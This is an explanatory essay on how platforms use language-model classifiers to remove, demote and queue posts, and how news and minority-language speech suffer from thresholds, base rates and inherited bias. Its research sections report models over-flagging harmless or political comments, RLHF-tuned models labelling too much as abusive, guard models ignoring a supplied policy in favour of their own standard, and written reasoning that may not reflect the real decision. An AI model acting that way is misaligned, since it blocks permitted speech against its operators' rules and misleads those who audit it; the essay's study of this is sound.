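# Language-model classifiers as gatekeepers of news, civic content and minority-language speech

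## How a label on a post decides who sees it

Content moderation means checking what people post on an online platform against the platform's rules and acting on posts that break them. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers for Facebook in 2023, or four million posts per reviewer per month. Programs therefore do most of the checking, and platforms increasingly build them on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.

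A classifier is a program that assigns a post to a category, usually with a score for how likely the post is to belong there. A risk label marks a post as harmful, unsafe, low in quality or otherwise unwanted. Most risk labels are applied to spam, scams and abuse, and few people object. Problems arise with posts that superficially resemble abuse. Reports of violence contain violent words, political argument is often angry, and people who write in a minority language may use words that rarely occur in a classifier's training data. Critics of these systems ask whose judgment the labels reflect, which speakers the mistakes affect, and whether those speakers can find out.

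### From upload to feed

Suppose a local newspaper posts a story about a protest where a speaker threatened a councillor, and the headline quotes the threat. The platform runs the text through several classifiers, including ones for hate speech, incitement and spam. The incitement classifier returns 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1.

That number does nothing by itself. The platform has also set thresholds, scores above which it acts, and it can tie a different action to each. Say it removes posts above 0.95 and sends posts between 0.50 and 0.95 to human reviewers. The story then stays up and joins the review queue, the ordered list of flagged posts that wait for a further decision. If the platform had put the removal line at 0.60, the same classifier and the same score would have ended in a deletion. (Nor does 0.62 automatically mean a 62% chance of a violation. It does only if about 62 of every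 100 posts with that score really break the rule, which someone has to check.)

The numbers are invented, but platforms do sort posts this way. In Lykouris and Weng's description of existing practice, a platform removes posts that score above an upper threshold, keeps those that score below a lower one, and has a person review the rest. Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020) describes much the same arrangement, with automatic removal when the system's confidence is very high and a ranked list for reviewers when it is lower. That description predates the move to language models, but a platform can replace the classifier without changing the rest of the pipeline.

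Gatekeeping is control over which messages reach an audience, at a point the messages have to pass. Journalism scholars use the word for newspaper editors, who print a few of the many stories on offer. On a social platform almost anyone can publish, so gatekeeping happens later, at distribution. It includes anything that changes how many people can come across a post, even if the post stays up on its author's page. A classifier is only one part of this process, because its score has no effect until people at the company choose a threshold and the action to take on posts that cross it.

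### What the platform can do, and what the author can notice

*Algorithmic Gatekeepers* (Wisniak, 2025) quotes the European Union's Digital Services Act, which counts removal, demotion, loss of advertising income and account suspension as content moderation. Some of these are much easier for a post's author to detect than others.

Removal is the easiest outcome for a user to notice, because the post is gone and Meta usually sends a notice. Meta's *Increasing Transparency through User Notifications* traces some of the detail in those notices to Meta's mistaken removal of an Instagram post about Abdullah Öcalan, a founder of the Kurdistan Workers' Party. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions, recommended that Meta tell users when it removes their posts and why. Meta then added detail to the notices it sends when it restricts a post after a government reports it as illegal.

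A platform can also keep a post out of recommendations. The newspaper's followers may still see the story, but the platform stops suggesting it to people who don't follow the newspaper. The newspaper can see only that the story reached few new readers, which often happens for ordinary reasons.

Demotion means showing a post to fewer people, or lower in a feed, without removing it. Meta's demotion rules are directly relevant to the newspaper's 0.62. Under *Content Likely Violating our Community Standards*, Meta reduces the distribution of posts that its systems predict are violations but that nobody has confirmed, in areas including hate speech, terrorism, and violence and incitement. If a violation is confirmed, Meta removes the post. According to Meta's *Types of Content We Demote*, last updated in July 2025, the size of the reduction can depend on how confident the system is and how often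 the poster has broken the rules before. A false positive, a permitted post that a classifier labels as a violation, can therefore hurt the author later if it goes on their record.

A platform can demote a post without suspecting that it breaks a rule. Several of the rules in the change log of Meta's *Content Distribution Guidelines* concern the quality of news. Meta stopped demoting articles without a byline in 2022 and dropped its signal for "broadly untrusted" news publishers in 2023. In July 2025 it withdrew fourteen guidelines at once, including one on unoriginal news articles. A newspaper could have gained or lost readers at each of those dates without changing what it published.

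An account whose posts have been demoted probably can't tell from its own numbers. Rogers (2025), in *Content Moderation across Social Media Platforms*, points out that removal leaves traces, such as the message where a video used to be, from which researchers can reconstruct what happened. A demoted post gets low engagement, but so may a post that bores its readers. Users speak of "shadow banning" when they suspect that a platform has hidden or demoted their posts without telling them. Personalised ranking makes demotion even harder to detect. Meta now lowers some borderline posts only for people who prefer not to see such material, so two readers who compare feeds may disagree about whether a post has been demoted.

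Authors who earn money from their posts can see a loss of advertising in their accounts, but no author can see a post's place in the review queue.

### Older classifiers, guard models and prompted models

The older type is a supervised classifier, a relatively small model trained to reproduce the labels that people have given thousands of examples by hand. It is fast and cheap to run, but it can detect only the categories it was trained on, so a new rule requires a new round of labelling. Kath, Badhe and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline*, write that such models may catch a plain insult but miss sarcasm or coded language.

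A guard model starts as a general-purpose language model, called the base model, which has already been trained on a broad range of language. Developers then fine-tune it, or train it further on examples, to judge whether a text breaks a list of safety rules. It needs fewer examples of each kind of abuse than a classifier trained from scratch, but the fine-tuning still largely fixes the list of rules.

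A platform can use a general language model as a classifier without training it specially for the task. In this method, called policy-as-prompt, the platform gives the model its written rule and the post, and asks for a verdict. Staff can change the rule by editing the text. OpenAI has said this lets a platform change a policy in hours instead of months, a claim Wisniak reports among others by developers. Small sites can also use the method, even if they employ nobody who can train a model. Unlike an older classifier, a language model can give a written reason for its verdict, though that reason may not describe how the model reached it.

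Platforms' use of language models is limited mostly by cost and speed. Kath and colleagues list cost, delay and determinism (whether the same post gets the same answer twice) among the open problems. They describe mixed systems as the usual remedy, with a small model screening every post and a language model judging the unclear cases. This makes it hard to tell which model is responsible for a mistake. If the newspaper's story disappears from feeds on a platform that uses language models, the small model may still have made the error.

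The end of Perspective marks the changeover about as well as any single event. Perspective is a free service from Jigsaw, a unit of Google, that scores comments for toxicity. It is a pure example of the older approach. According to the official account, quoted by the forum-software maker Discourse, Perspective was trained on internet comments that people had rated from very toxic to very healthy, where "toxic" meant rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to drive someone out of a discussion. Jigsaw's *Research* mentions a public competition built on some two million such comments. Publishers used the scores to sort their comment sections, and researchers used them as a standard measure.

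Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, on Perspective's site, gives December 31, 2026 as the last day of service and offers no direct help with moving elsewhere. Jigsaw explains that AI capabilities "have evolved" and that demand for a standalone tool has fallen. The notice does not name language models as the replacement, but users drew that conclusion. When someone on Discourse's support forum asked whether to "switch to general LLM solutions", the answer was yes.

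### Why most flags can be wrong

A classifier that labels nearly every post correctly can still be wrong about most of the posts it flags. For example, if 1% of 1,000,000 posts break a rule, there are 10,000 violations and 990,000 permitted posts. A classifier that catches 95% of the violations and wrongly flags 2% of the permitted posts would make 9,500 correct flags and 19,800 wrong ones. About a third of its 29,300 flags would be correct.

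In general, if *b* is the share of posts that break the rule (the base rate), *c* the share of violations caught and *f* the false positive rate, then the share of flags that are right is

*bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

When *b* is small, the second term in the denominator dominates, and a better catch rate hardly helps. For some rules, *b* is very small. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) reports that hate speech made up 0.10 to 0.11% of content views on Facebook in the third quarter of 2020. This is a share of views, not posts, but it gives the order of magnitude.

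| | Base case | Group with a 4% false positive rate | Rule that 0.1% of posts break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Violations | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Correct flags | 9,500 | 9,500 | 950 |
| Wrong flags | 19,800 | 39,600 | 19,980 |
| Share of flags that are right | 32% | 19% | 5% |

The middle column is the most relevant to dialects and minority languages. People in that group break the rule as often as everyone else, and the classifier catches their violations equally well, but it wrongly flags 4% of their permitted posts instead of 2%. This difference alone lowers the share of flags that are correct from a third to under a fifth. For a newsroom in the group that publishes 20 permitted posts a day, the chance of at least one wrong flag each day rises from 33% to 56%, if the errors are independent. Overall accuracy would barely change, especially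 if the group is small.

Suppose the platform raises the threshold, and the classifier now catches 70% of violations and wrongly flags 0.2% of permitted posts. Then 7,000 flags are right and 1,980 are wrong, so 78% are right, but 3,000 violations get through, up from 500. No setting removes both kinds of error. Whoever sets the threshold is deciding how many wrongly flagged news stories to accept to avoid missing a threat, even if they don't think of it that way.

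### Waiting for a reviewer

Human review is supposed to catch the wrong flags. The base case has 29,300 flags. If they arrive over one day and reviewers can handle 10,000 a day, working in order of arrival from an empty queue, a story flagged at 1 a.m. waits nearly two hours. One flagged at noon waits about 23 hours, and one flagged at the following midnight waits about 46. If the same volume comes in every day, the wait after a week is 13 days.

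Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan (2023), in *The Half-Life of a Tweet*, estimated that the median tweet gets half of its views in about 80 minutes, and that about 95% of tweets get practically no views after 24 hours. Speeds differ on other platforms, but on these figures almost nobody will see the noon story after a reviewer clears it. The delay does little harm if the platform leaves the story at full reach during the review, but if it demotes the story, the loss of views is permanent.

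Platforms rank posts for review rather than taking them in order of arrival. Meta ranks them by severity, by how fast people are sharing them and by how likely they are to be violations. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues, 2025) describes three ordering rules in use: by probability of violation alone, by that probability times recent views, or by that probability times predicted future views. Any of these is sensible if the aim is to stop harmful posts from spreading. On the last rule, the newspaper's story, with a 0.62 probability of violation and perhaps 3,000 future views, scores 1,860. A probable scam with a probability of 0.95 and 50,000 future views scores 47,500. Because reviewers can check only 10,000 of the 29,300 candidate posts, a doubtful flag on a small outlet's story may never reach a person.

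These rules try to minimise the predicted number of views of violating posts. They don't count the readers a permitted post loses while it is demoted. But the model that Lykouris and Weng propose also penalises wrongful removal, for as long as the post would have had an audience.

Better scheduling may lengthen some waits. Gocmen and colleagues, two of whom work at Meta, show that it can be better to leave a new post unreviewed until it becomes clear whether it will spread, and to review more predictable posts in the meantime. In their simulations, the method saved 11 to 20% of reviewer hours. But most people would have read a breaking story during that wait.

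A review queue can be slow even when it isn't overloaded. Makhijani and colleagues, who built a simulator of Facebook's review system, give an example in which moving one queue to another office raised the share of time reviewers there were busy from 96.4% to 99.6%, and the average wait from 189 seconds to 1,343. Facebook also divided its queues by language and market, and passed a job from queue to queue if no available reviewer had the skills for it. A language with only a few reviewers has little spare capacity, so its speakers probably wait longest, though the simulation did not test that.

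The order of review can also favour public affairs. In another simulation, a classifier multiplied the review priority of posts it recognised as being about civic issues, health or COVID-19. A multiplier of 4 achieved at least half of the possible gain in review of those topics and reduced coverage of everything else only modestly. Whether faster review helps the newspaper depends on what the platform does to the story before the review. Under *Posts that indicate suspicious virality*, a rule Meta dropped in July 2025, the company could limit a post that spread unexpectedly widely, especially outside the poster's own country, as eyewitness footage of a protest can. The limit lasted until Meta had checked the poster's identity or reviewed the post.

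### What a multiplier of 0.5 does

A platform builds each reader's feed by giving every candidate post a ranking score, based mostly on how likely the reader is to respond, and showing the highest-scoring posts first. This score is separate from the risk score. A simple way to demote a post is to multiply its ranking score by a number below one.

Suppose ten posts in a reader's feed have scores of 0.90, 0.80, 0.72, 0.65, 0.58, 0.51, 0.45, 0.38, 0.30 and 0.22. A newspaper's story ranks second with 0.80. A multiplier of 0.5 lowers its score to 0.40 and its rank to seventh, so a reader who stops after five posts doesn't see it.

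Halving a post's score can therefore cut its audience by much more or much less than half, depending on how closely other posts compete with it. In this case, the reader no longer saw the story. If the story had scored 0.95 and its nearest rival 0.45, it would have kept first place with its halved score of 0.475. If two hundred other posts had scored between 0.40 and 0.80, it would have fallen two hundred places. The penalty is harshest in a crowded feed, as on the day of a big story, when many newsrooms post about it at once.

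## Where a classifier's idea of risk comes from

A platform's staff choose the multiplier that demotes a post and the threshold that triggers it. The risk score comes from a model, and people at other companies may have made most of the choices behind it. Wisniak writes that companies without their own language model typically take one from a large developer and fine-tune or prompt it, and that several start-ups sell models already fine-tuned for moderation. The newspaper's 0.62 could easily come from a model that nobody at the platform trained.

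Such a classifier may well inherit the values of its base model, but people also decide what counts as harmful at several later points. A wrong flag looks the same whether it came from the base model or from one of those later decisions.

### Who decides, and who can check

In pretraining, the longest stage of training, a base model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. The developer then tunes the model to give answers that people prefer and to refuse dangerous requests, often through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the kinds of answer that human raters like. The other four rows of the table cover turning that model into a classifier and using it.

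| Layer | The decision | Who makes it | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | Which websites, books and forums the model learns from | The base model's developer | Usually only the developer |
| Preference and safety tuning | Which answers to reward and which requests to refuse | The developer and the raters it pays | The public in outline, rarely in detail |
| Harm categories | Which kinds of harm to look for, and how to define them | The guard model's developer, or an industry body | Anyone, for most open models |
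| Fine-tuning examples | Which texts count as examples of each harm | The developer, its labellers and sometimes another language model | Anyone, if the developer publishes them |
| Policy prompt | How to word the platform's rule for the model | Policy staff and engineers at the platform | Platform staff; users see only the public rules |
| Threshold | How high a score must be before the platform acts | The platform | Platform staff |

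Many developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produced. Outsiders can then run as many test posts through the model as they like, but the weights don't show what data it learned from. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) compares eleven moderation models. Four come with their fine-tuning data, four with weights alone, and three with neither. *CoPE* adds that even systems with public harm categories often rely on unpublished severity data to set their thresholds.

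OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that an older classifier is never given the written policy and has to infer it, sometimes wrongly, from what the labelled texts have in common. Bernard (2025), in *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation*, reports a talk by Ratnakar Pawar, an engineer at Sony PlayStation, about classifiers that scored posts celebrating an identity group as likely to be discriminatory. They had been trained on past moderation cases, in which those groups were mentioned mostly in abuse. Pawar's company used a language model to write more varied examples, and false positives fell without a matching rise in missed abuse. Bernard gives no figures, but if new examples reduced the errors, the old ones had probably caused them.

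### From two logits to a score

Suppose the platform asks a guard model whether the protest story incites violence, and the model has to answer Yes or No. Language models produce text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Before each one, the model computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and a higher logit makes that token more likely. Google's ShieldGemma guard models, among others, get a risk score by taking the logits for "Yes" and "No" and ignoring the rest. If these are *y* and *n*, the score is

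*P*(Yes) = exp(*y*) / (exp(*y*) + exp(*n*)),

where exp(*y*) means the constant *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *y*. Say the logits are 1.2 for "Yes" and 0.8 for "No". Their exponentials are 3.32 and 2.23, and 3.32 divided by 5.55 is about 0.60. A platform with a threshold of 0.5 flags the story, and one with a threshold of 0.7 doesn't.

Only the gap between the logits matters, so logits of 5.2 and 4.8 would also give 0.60. A score of 0.7 requires a gap of about 0.85, so another 0.45 on the "Yes" logit would have led both platforms to flag the story. More cautious safety tuning or a reworded prompt could add that much, but the score wouldn't show the cause. The formula also hides ambiguity, because the score would still be 0.60 if the most likely first word were the "It" of "It depends".

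### A hazard list written for chatbots

Meta's Llama Guard, a family of open guard models, uses a hazard list from MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks. The categories in Llama Guard 4 are violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, defamation, specialised advice (such as medical or legal), privacy, intellectual property, indiscriminate weapons, hate, suicide and self-harm, sexual content, elections, and code interpreter abuse, which Meta added itself.

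Each category is defined in a sentence or two about what a chatbot might say to a user. Chakrabarti and colleagues warn that guard models built to check chatbots may not suit posts written by people. News coverage illustrates the problem. The violent crimes category covers text that enables, encourages or endorses such crimes. A headline that quotes a threat against a councillor does none of these on an ordinary reading, but a detailed account of how an attacker got past security guards arguably enables another attack. The hate category covers text that demeans or dehumanises people for characteristics such as race or religion. A report that quotes a slur to expose the politician who used it contains demeaning text, and the definition doesn't settle whether a quotation counts. Neither definition has an exception for news, condemnation or satire.

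The elections category covers false information about how, when or where to vote. If a court extends voting hours on polling day, a model that finished training months earlier may classify an accurate report of the change as false.

The model's earlier training fills any gaps in the definitions. Changing the model doesn't necessarily change the list. *CourtGuard* (2026) describes a test in which researchers prompted an OpenAI model with detailed MLCommons policies.

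### What the base model contributes

The clearest experiment on what a classifier inherits from its pretraining text used RoBERTa, a small and now very old language model from 2019. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) made four versions of RoBERTa by continuing its pretraining separately on left-leaning news, right-leaning news, left-leaning Reddit forums and right-leaning Reddit forums. They first removed text that a classifier marked as hateful. They then trained all four versions to detect hate speech with the same labelled examples and settings, so the versions differed only in their extra pretraining text.

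On one of the two hate speech datasets, the four versions had almost the same overall balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on hateful and on other posts), between 88.3% and 88.8%. They differed more by target. On hate against Black people, the left-leaning news version scored 89.9 and the right-leaning Reddit version 88.0. On hate against white people, the right-leaning Reddit version did best, with 86.9, and the left-leaning Reddit version worst, with 85.1. Political leaning doesn't neatly explain these differences, because the right-leaning Reddit version also did worst on hate against men, where its leaning would suggest a good score.

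Feng and colleagues found a similar split in misinformation detection. The left-leaning versions were stricter with false claims from right-leaning outlets and more lenient with those from CNN and the *New York Times*, and the right-leaning versions did the opposite. Combining the partisan versions raised balanced accuracy to 90.9%, from an average of 87.2% for single versions, so the versions evidently made different mistakes.

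Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, tested eleven language models on comments that human raters had judged harmless. Every model wrongly flagged a larger share of the comments with offensive words than of those without. But comments with offensive words are a minority, and about half of GPT-4o's wrong flags fell on comments without any. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, labelled the comment "Yes you are." as toxic.

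To look for other triggers, the researchers asked three of the models to imagine who had written a short comment and in what situation, then measured which topics were stronger in the imagined scene than in the comment. The scenes added more debate, conspiracy and politics to comments that a model had wrongly flagged than to those it had correctly passed. Wang and colleagues stress that an imagined scene isn't a record of how a model classified a comment, so they also tested the effect of topic directly by starting each of 5,000 harmless comments with a phrase that placed it in a discussion of some topic. The table gives the change in the false positive rate, in percentage points, compared with a neutral phrase.

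| Topic in the added phrase | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | +0.26 | +0.90 | +0.60 |
| Republicans | +0.16 | +1.16 | +1.06 |
| Democrats | 0.00 | +0.38 | +0.18 |
| Workplace | +0.14 | +0.36 | −0.54 |

These effects are small, at most about 12 extra wrong flags per 1,000 harmless comments, but they could still matter on a large platform. If its false positive rate were 2%, an increase of one percentage point would mean 50% more wrong flags.

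The experiment shows that a political setting can change a verdict, but not why. Wang and colleagues suggest skewed pretraining text and over-strict safety tuning as plausible contributors, but did not test either. Political arguments online may be ruder than average, so a model could have learned a pattern that holds for such comments in general and applied it unfairly to a harmless one.

There is similar evidence about safety tuning. Kath and colleagues describe work by Zhang (2025), who found that two models tuned with RLHF, LLaMA-2-Chat and GPT-3.5, labelled too much text as abusive, while two models tuned to follow instructions, Flan-T5 and OPT-IML, labelled too little. Both patterns held across several datasets and prompts. But the models also differ in size and pretraining, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the tuning.

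Feng and colleagues demonstrated inheritance in a small model whose extra pretraining they controlled. Outsiders can only infer it in the large commercial models. Those models' errors follow a pattern that their training could plausibly have produced, but outsiders can't retrain them on different text to see whether the pattern goes away.

### When punctuation changes the verdict

Under policy-as-prompt, seemingly trivial choices of wording can change the results. *Policy-as-Prompt*, by Palla, Redondo García and colleagues at Spotify (2025), tested this on requests that people had typed to create playlists. Moderators had helped to label 2,115 of them, and the six labels included hate, self-harm and "not violating". The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini several versions of the same policies. One had different punctuation, one was more concise, one was wordier, and one used bullet points and sections.

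The structured version was the most accurate and the wordy one the least. The version with altered punctuation and the concise one averaged 78.90% and 78.97%, a difference well within chance, yet they gave different verdicts on some of the same requests. Researchers use the term predictive multiplicity for models or prompts that are equally accurate overall but disagree about individual cases. Average accuracy doesn't show how often they disagree, because two prompts that each get 21% of cases wrong might make identical mistakes or disagree about as many as 42% of cases.

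A platform that tests both prompts would see no reason to prefer either, and might choose one because it is shorter. Some users would then lose posts that the other prompt would have allowed. Palla and colleagues point out that responsibility for such a decision is hard to assign, since a policy writer, an engineer and the model's provider all contributed to it. They suggest that platforms record every change to a prompt and the reason for it.

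They also worry that staff will start to write rules that a model handles well instead of rules that users need. An exception for news reporting seems likely to be dropped, because it depends on context. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) goes further and argues that no prompt can replace deliberation and appeals, because the meaning of a post depends on time, context and intention.

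Chance in training has a similar effect. Chakrabarti and colleagues cite Gomez and colleagues (2024), who found that fine-tuned language models can disagree about the same post because of small differences in training, such as the random seed (the number that starts off a program's random choices). Because nobody chooses a seed for political reasons, an error that depends on one differs from a value-laden misclassification, which follows from a contestable judgment about what is harmful or important.

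This makes a single error weak evidence of a value judgment. If a platform wrongly flags one political post, a different seed or a few commas might have cleared it. The evidence has to come from errors that lean the same way across many posts, and preferably across several prompts and models. Wang and colleagues' test with added phrases meets most of that standard. It compares the same 5,000 comments in different settings on three models, but it uses only one template for the phrase.

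### Models trained to follow the rule in front of them

Some developers accept that general models' earlier training influences their classifications too much, and have tried to reduce that influence through further training. CoPE is a small model from Zentropi, a start-up founded by Dave Willner and Samidh Chakrabarti, who both used to work at Facebook. Bernard reports Willner's claim that CoPE is less influenced by prior conceptions than the leading general models.

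CoPE's developers wrote many policies on the same subject that contradict one another. A broad hate speech policy might ban even subtle slights against many groups, while a narrow one might ban only violent threats against a few. The developers then trained CoPE on examples in which the same post was labelled a violation under one policy and permitted under another. A model that had learned only what hate speech usually looks like would get many of these cases wrong, so CoPE had to use the text of the policy.

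But the labels came largely from SafetyKit, a moderation tool that ran on GPT-4. The team ran each set of posts through it under two wordings of the same policy, and checked by hand only the posts whose two labels differed. This is a good way to find unclear wording. But if GPT-4 mislabeled some kind of post the same way under both wordings, the check would have missed it and CoPE would have learned the mistake.

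On the team's own hate speech test, CoPE caught 93% of violations, against 78% for OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o, but 11% of CoPE's flags were wrong, against 3% of GPT-4o's. On a public hate speech dataset, 20% of CoPE's flags and 9% of GPT-4o's were wrong, and on harassment almost a third of CoPE's were. These results don't test Willner's claim directly, because a model can be accurate overall and still fall back on its earlier training in the cases it gets wrong. Chakrabarti and colleagues write that CoPE inherits risks of bias from its base model, Google's Gemma 2, and that they haven't audited it systematically across demographic groups. They trained and tested it only in English. They also left out rules that depend on whether a claim is true or what its author intended, and a decision about a news story often depends on both.

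OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, from October 2025, takes a policy and a post, writes out its reasoning and then gives a verdict. OpenAI describes reasoning-based approaches like this one as "less limited by the details of their previous training". Its tests support the weaker claim that extra training helps a model apply a policy. In one test, reported in *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the model gets several policies at once and scores only if its verdict is right under all of them. The larger version scored 46.3%, and the model it was built from scored 32.5%. OpenAI warns that the written reasoning may not reflect the policy the model was given.

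Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at ByteDance, TikTok's founding company, set a harder test in *SafePyramid*. A model has to read a conversation between a user and a chatbot, along with a policy of 16 to 33 rules on average, and name exactly the rules the conversation breaks. In the easiest version, each rule stands alone. A harder one adds exceptions and conditions, and the hardest also rewrites the policy in invented terms.

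| Exactly right | Separate rules | With exceptions and conditions | In invented terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

The scoring is strict, since a typical conversation breaks about six rules and a single mistake counts as failure. Even so, gpt-oss-safeguard handled exceptions very poorly until the researchers identified for it which parts of the policy applied to each rule. An exemption for journalism is this kind of exception. The last column comes closest to testing independence from earlier training, because no model could have learned the invented terms beforehand. But unfamiliar terms also make any policy harder to follow, so the low scores don't prove that previously learned values interfered.

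Models commonly matched keywords without checking who was speaking. GPT-5.5 sometimes treated a statement that the chatbot had attributed to someone else, or denied, as the chatbot's own view. This error bears directly on news because newspapers routinely report what other people say.

Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, tested more directly whether a model is using the policy. They took texts that broke a rule, then deleted that rule and kept the others, so that the correct verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B, a small general model, switched its verdict to "safe" in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned in writing first. DynaGuard-8B, a guard model built to follow supplied policies, switched in only 36%. Just reordering the rules cut DynaGuard-8B's accuracy from 81.7% to 74.2%.

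All three flagged very little without a policy, but once DynaGuard had one, it often seemed to apply its own standard of what was bad. Li and colleagues were arguing for a rival model of their own, and they didn't test CoPE or gpt-oss-safeguard. Both are free to download, so anyone with a written policy and some labelled posts could run the same check on them.

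## The case for calling classifiers editors, and the case against

Critics often compare a platform's classifiers to newspaper editors, usually to complain that the programs have an editor's power without an editor's duties. As an argument, the complaint has four premises:

1. Risk labels help decide which lawful posts people see.
2. Those decisions rest on values that reasonable people dispute.
3. No identifiable person made the decision or can defend it.
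4. The people affected can't see the decision or get it changed.

If all four are true, somebody's values are shaping public debate without anyone being accountable for them. Wisniak comes close to that conclusion, writing that a handful of base models shape public discourse "with almost no democratic accountability".

Labels clearly affect lawful posts, because platforms prohibit a lot of material that is legal, at least in the United States, including nudity and most hate speech. It is less clear how much the labels matter. The programs that predict what a reader will respond to score every post in a feed, while risk labels affect only the few posts they mark. If a newspaper loses half its readers, those predictions may be the cause, and critics who look only at risk labels will then blame the wrong program.

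Hardly anyone disputes the values behind a rule against phishing, but rules against harmful speech are more contested. Kath and colleagues describe work by Hartvigsen (2022), in which people agreed only moderately on whether subtly toxic statements were harmful, and by Yao (2024), in which people inclined to belittle themselves labelled significantly more messages as harmful than others did. A classifier trained on such labels has to apply some of these people's judgments over others'. Platforms themselves insist in American courts that their rules express values, because the law there protects editorial judgment.

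The claim that no identifiable person made the decision is too strong. Somebody chose the harm categories behind the newspaper's score of 0.62, and somebody at the platform wrote the prompt and set the threshold, though nobody judged this particular story. Defenders of the platforms can reply that a company that could have chosen another model is responsible for the results, much as a newspaper is responsible for a freelancer's mistakes. That seems right about blame, but it doesn't give the newspaper anyone who can explain the decision. Interviewed by Hendrix (2025) in *Considering the Human Rights Impacts of LLM Content Moderation*, Wisniak asks whether users should appeal to the platform, and whether the platform should then appeal to the model's supplier, when neither company may know how the model produced its result.

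The last premise is partly true. Platforms usually tell authors when they remove a post but rarely when they demote one, although European law requires them to give reasons for both. Policy-as-prompt could make the decisions easier to inspect, because a platform can publish its prompt, and older classifiers don't have one. This helps only if the platform publishes the prompt and the model follows it.

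### Mr. Gates and his reasons

The comparison with editors goes back to *The "Gate Keeper"* (1950), in which the American journalism scholar David Manning White studied a wire editor at a newspaper in a small Midwestern city, whom he called Mr. Gates. The editor chose which news agency stories the paper would print. For one week in February 1949, he kept every story he rejected and wrote his reason on it. He used about a tenth of the material. He often rejected a story because he had run out of space or had already picked another version, but some of his notes said "propaganda" or "B.S.", and White concluded that the choices were highly subjective.

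Still, Mr. Gates could say why he had dropped a story. He belonged to a profession with standards of accuracy and fairness, and his colleagues could think less of him if he ignored those standards. His newspaper put its name on the result, so readers knew where to complain. A classifier has no reputation to lose, and the reasons a language model gives for a decision may not be the real ones.

This comparison makes editors look better than they were, though. Mr. Gates wrote his notes for a researcher, and the reporters whose stories he rejected never saw them. In 1956 Walter Gieber published a study of sixteen wire editors and found them mostly passive, preoccupied with deadlines and filling the page, and inclined to take what the agencies sent. A platform's human reviewers resemble Gieber's editors more than the ideal one. They work fast and don't sign their decisions, and the author of a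 post rarely learns their reasons. The complaint that classifiers make mistakes and their decisions go unexplained also applies to much of the human work they replaced.

Later scholars studied the values built into the software. Michael DeVito, in *From Editors to Algorithms* (2017), used Facebook's patents, press releases and financial filings to work out how its News Feed chose stories. He found that ties between friends mattered most, whereas an editor would also have considered whether a story was important.

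Risk classifiers estimate what might be wrong with a post, and their scores don't measure how much the public needs to know what it says. In this respect, a classifier is more like a newspaper's libel lawyer than its editor. Even when the lawyer is right that a story is risky, the editor still weighs that risk against the value of printing it. When a platform acts automatically on a score, nobody weighs the two for an individual story. People can do so only in advance, for whole categories, by writing exceptions into the rules or raising the threshold for news.

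### Is a delegated choice still speech?

American courts have considered the comparison for a different reason. The First Amendment restrains the government, so a newspaper generally has no First Amendment claim against a private platform that demotes its story. But the platform can invoke the amendment against a state that tries to regulate its moderation, and it wants to count as an editor for that purpose.

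Florida and Texas both passed laws limiting how large platforms could moderate posts, and NetChoice, a trade group, sued. The U.S. Supreme Court decided the cases together in *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024). The majority sent both cases back because the lower courts hadn't considered everything the laws covered. It also wrote that, on the evidence so far, the First Amendment protects the editorial judgments behind Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage. In a footnote, it left open whether the same protection applies to feeds that respond only to users' behaviour and apply no standards for content.

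Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined the majority and wrote separately about automation. If people at a platform decide to remove posts that promote a certain candidate, they might build an algorithm to find and delete them. Barrett wrote that the algorithm carries out a human choice, so the First Amendment protects it even if no person looks at the individual posts. She then asked whether a human being has made an expressive choice when the owners "hand the reins to an AI tool" and tell it to remove whatever is "hateful", leaving a language model to determine what the word covers. She didn't answer, but suggested that technology may weaken the connection between a removal and the human judgment that the Constitution protects.

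If the answer is no, a state might be able to override the model's removals without justifying itself under the First Amendment. A post on the legal blog *The Volokh Conspiracy*, carried by Reason (2025), points out that Justices Alito, Thomas and Gorsuch raised a similar doubt, asking whether decisions that a system's own programmers can't explain are as expressive as human ones. Four of the nine justices have therefore raised the issue.

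Commentators disagree about how far the First Amendment protects algorithmic moderation. In *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class*, the privacy group EPIC reads the majority in *Moody v. NetChoice* as protecting only moderation based on community guidelines. Barthold, in *Barrett's Moody Concurrence*, calls Barrett's reasoning "wholly wrong" and argues that the First Amendment protects algorithms and AI.

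Two federal trial judges came close to Barrett's question in 2026. In June, Judge Robert Hinkle addressed Florida's claim that algorithms choose posts without human involvement (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Florida, *Order Denying Summary Judgment*, 2026). He wrote that people adopt the standards and build algorithms that incorporate them, and that the First Amendment covers "mixed curation", in which human discretion drives some of the choices and algorithms or AI drive others (quoted in Masnick, *Judge Says Florida's Social Media Law Is "Literally Impossible" To Obey*, 2026). Hinkle still denied both sides' requests for judgment without a trial.

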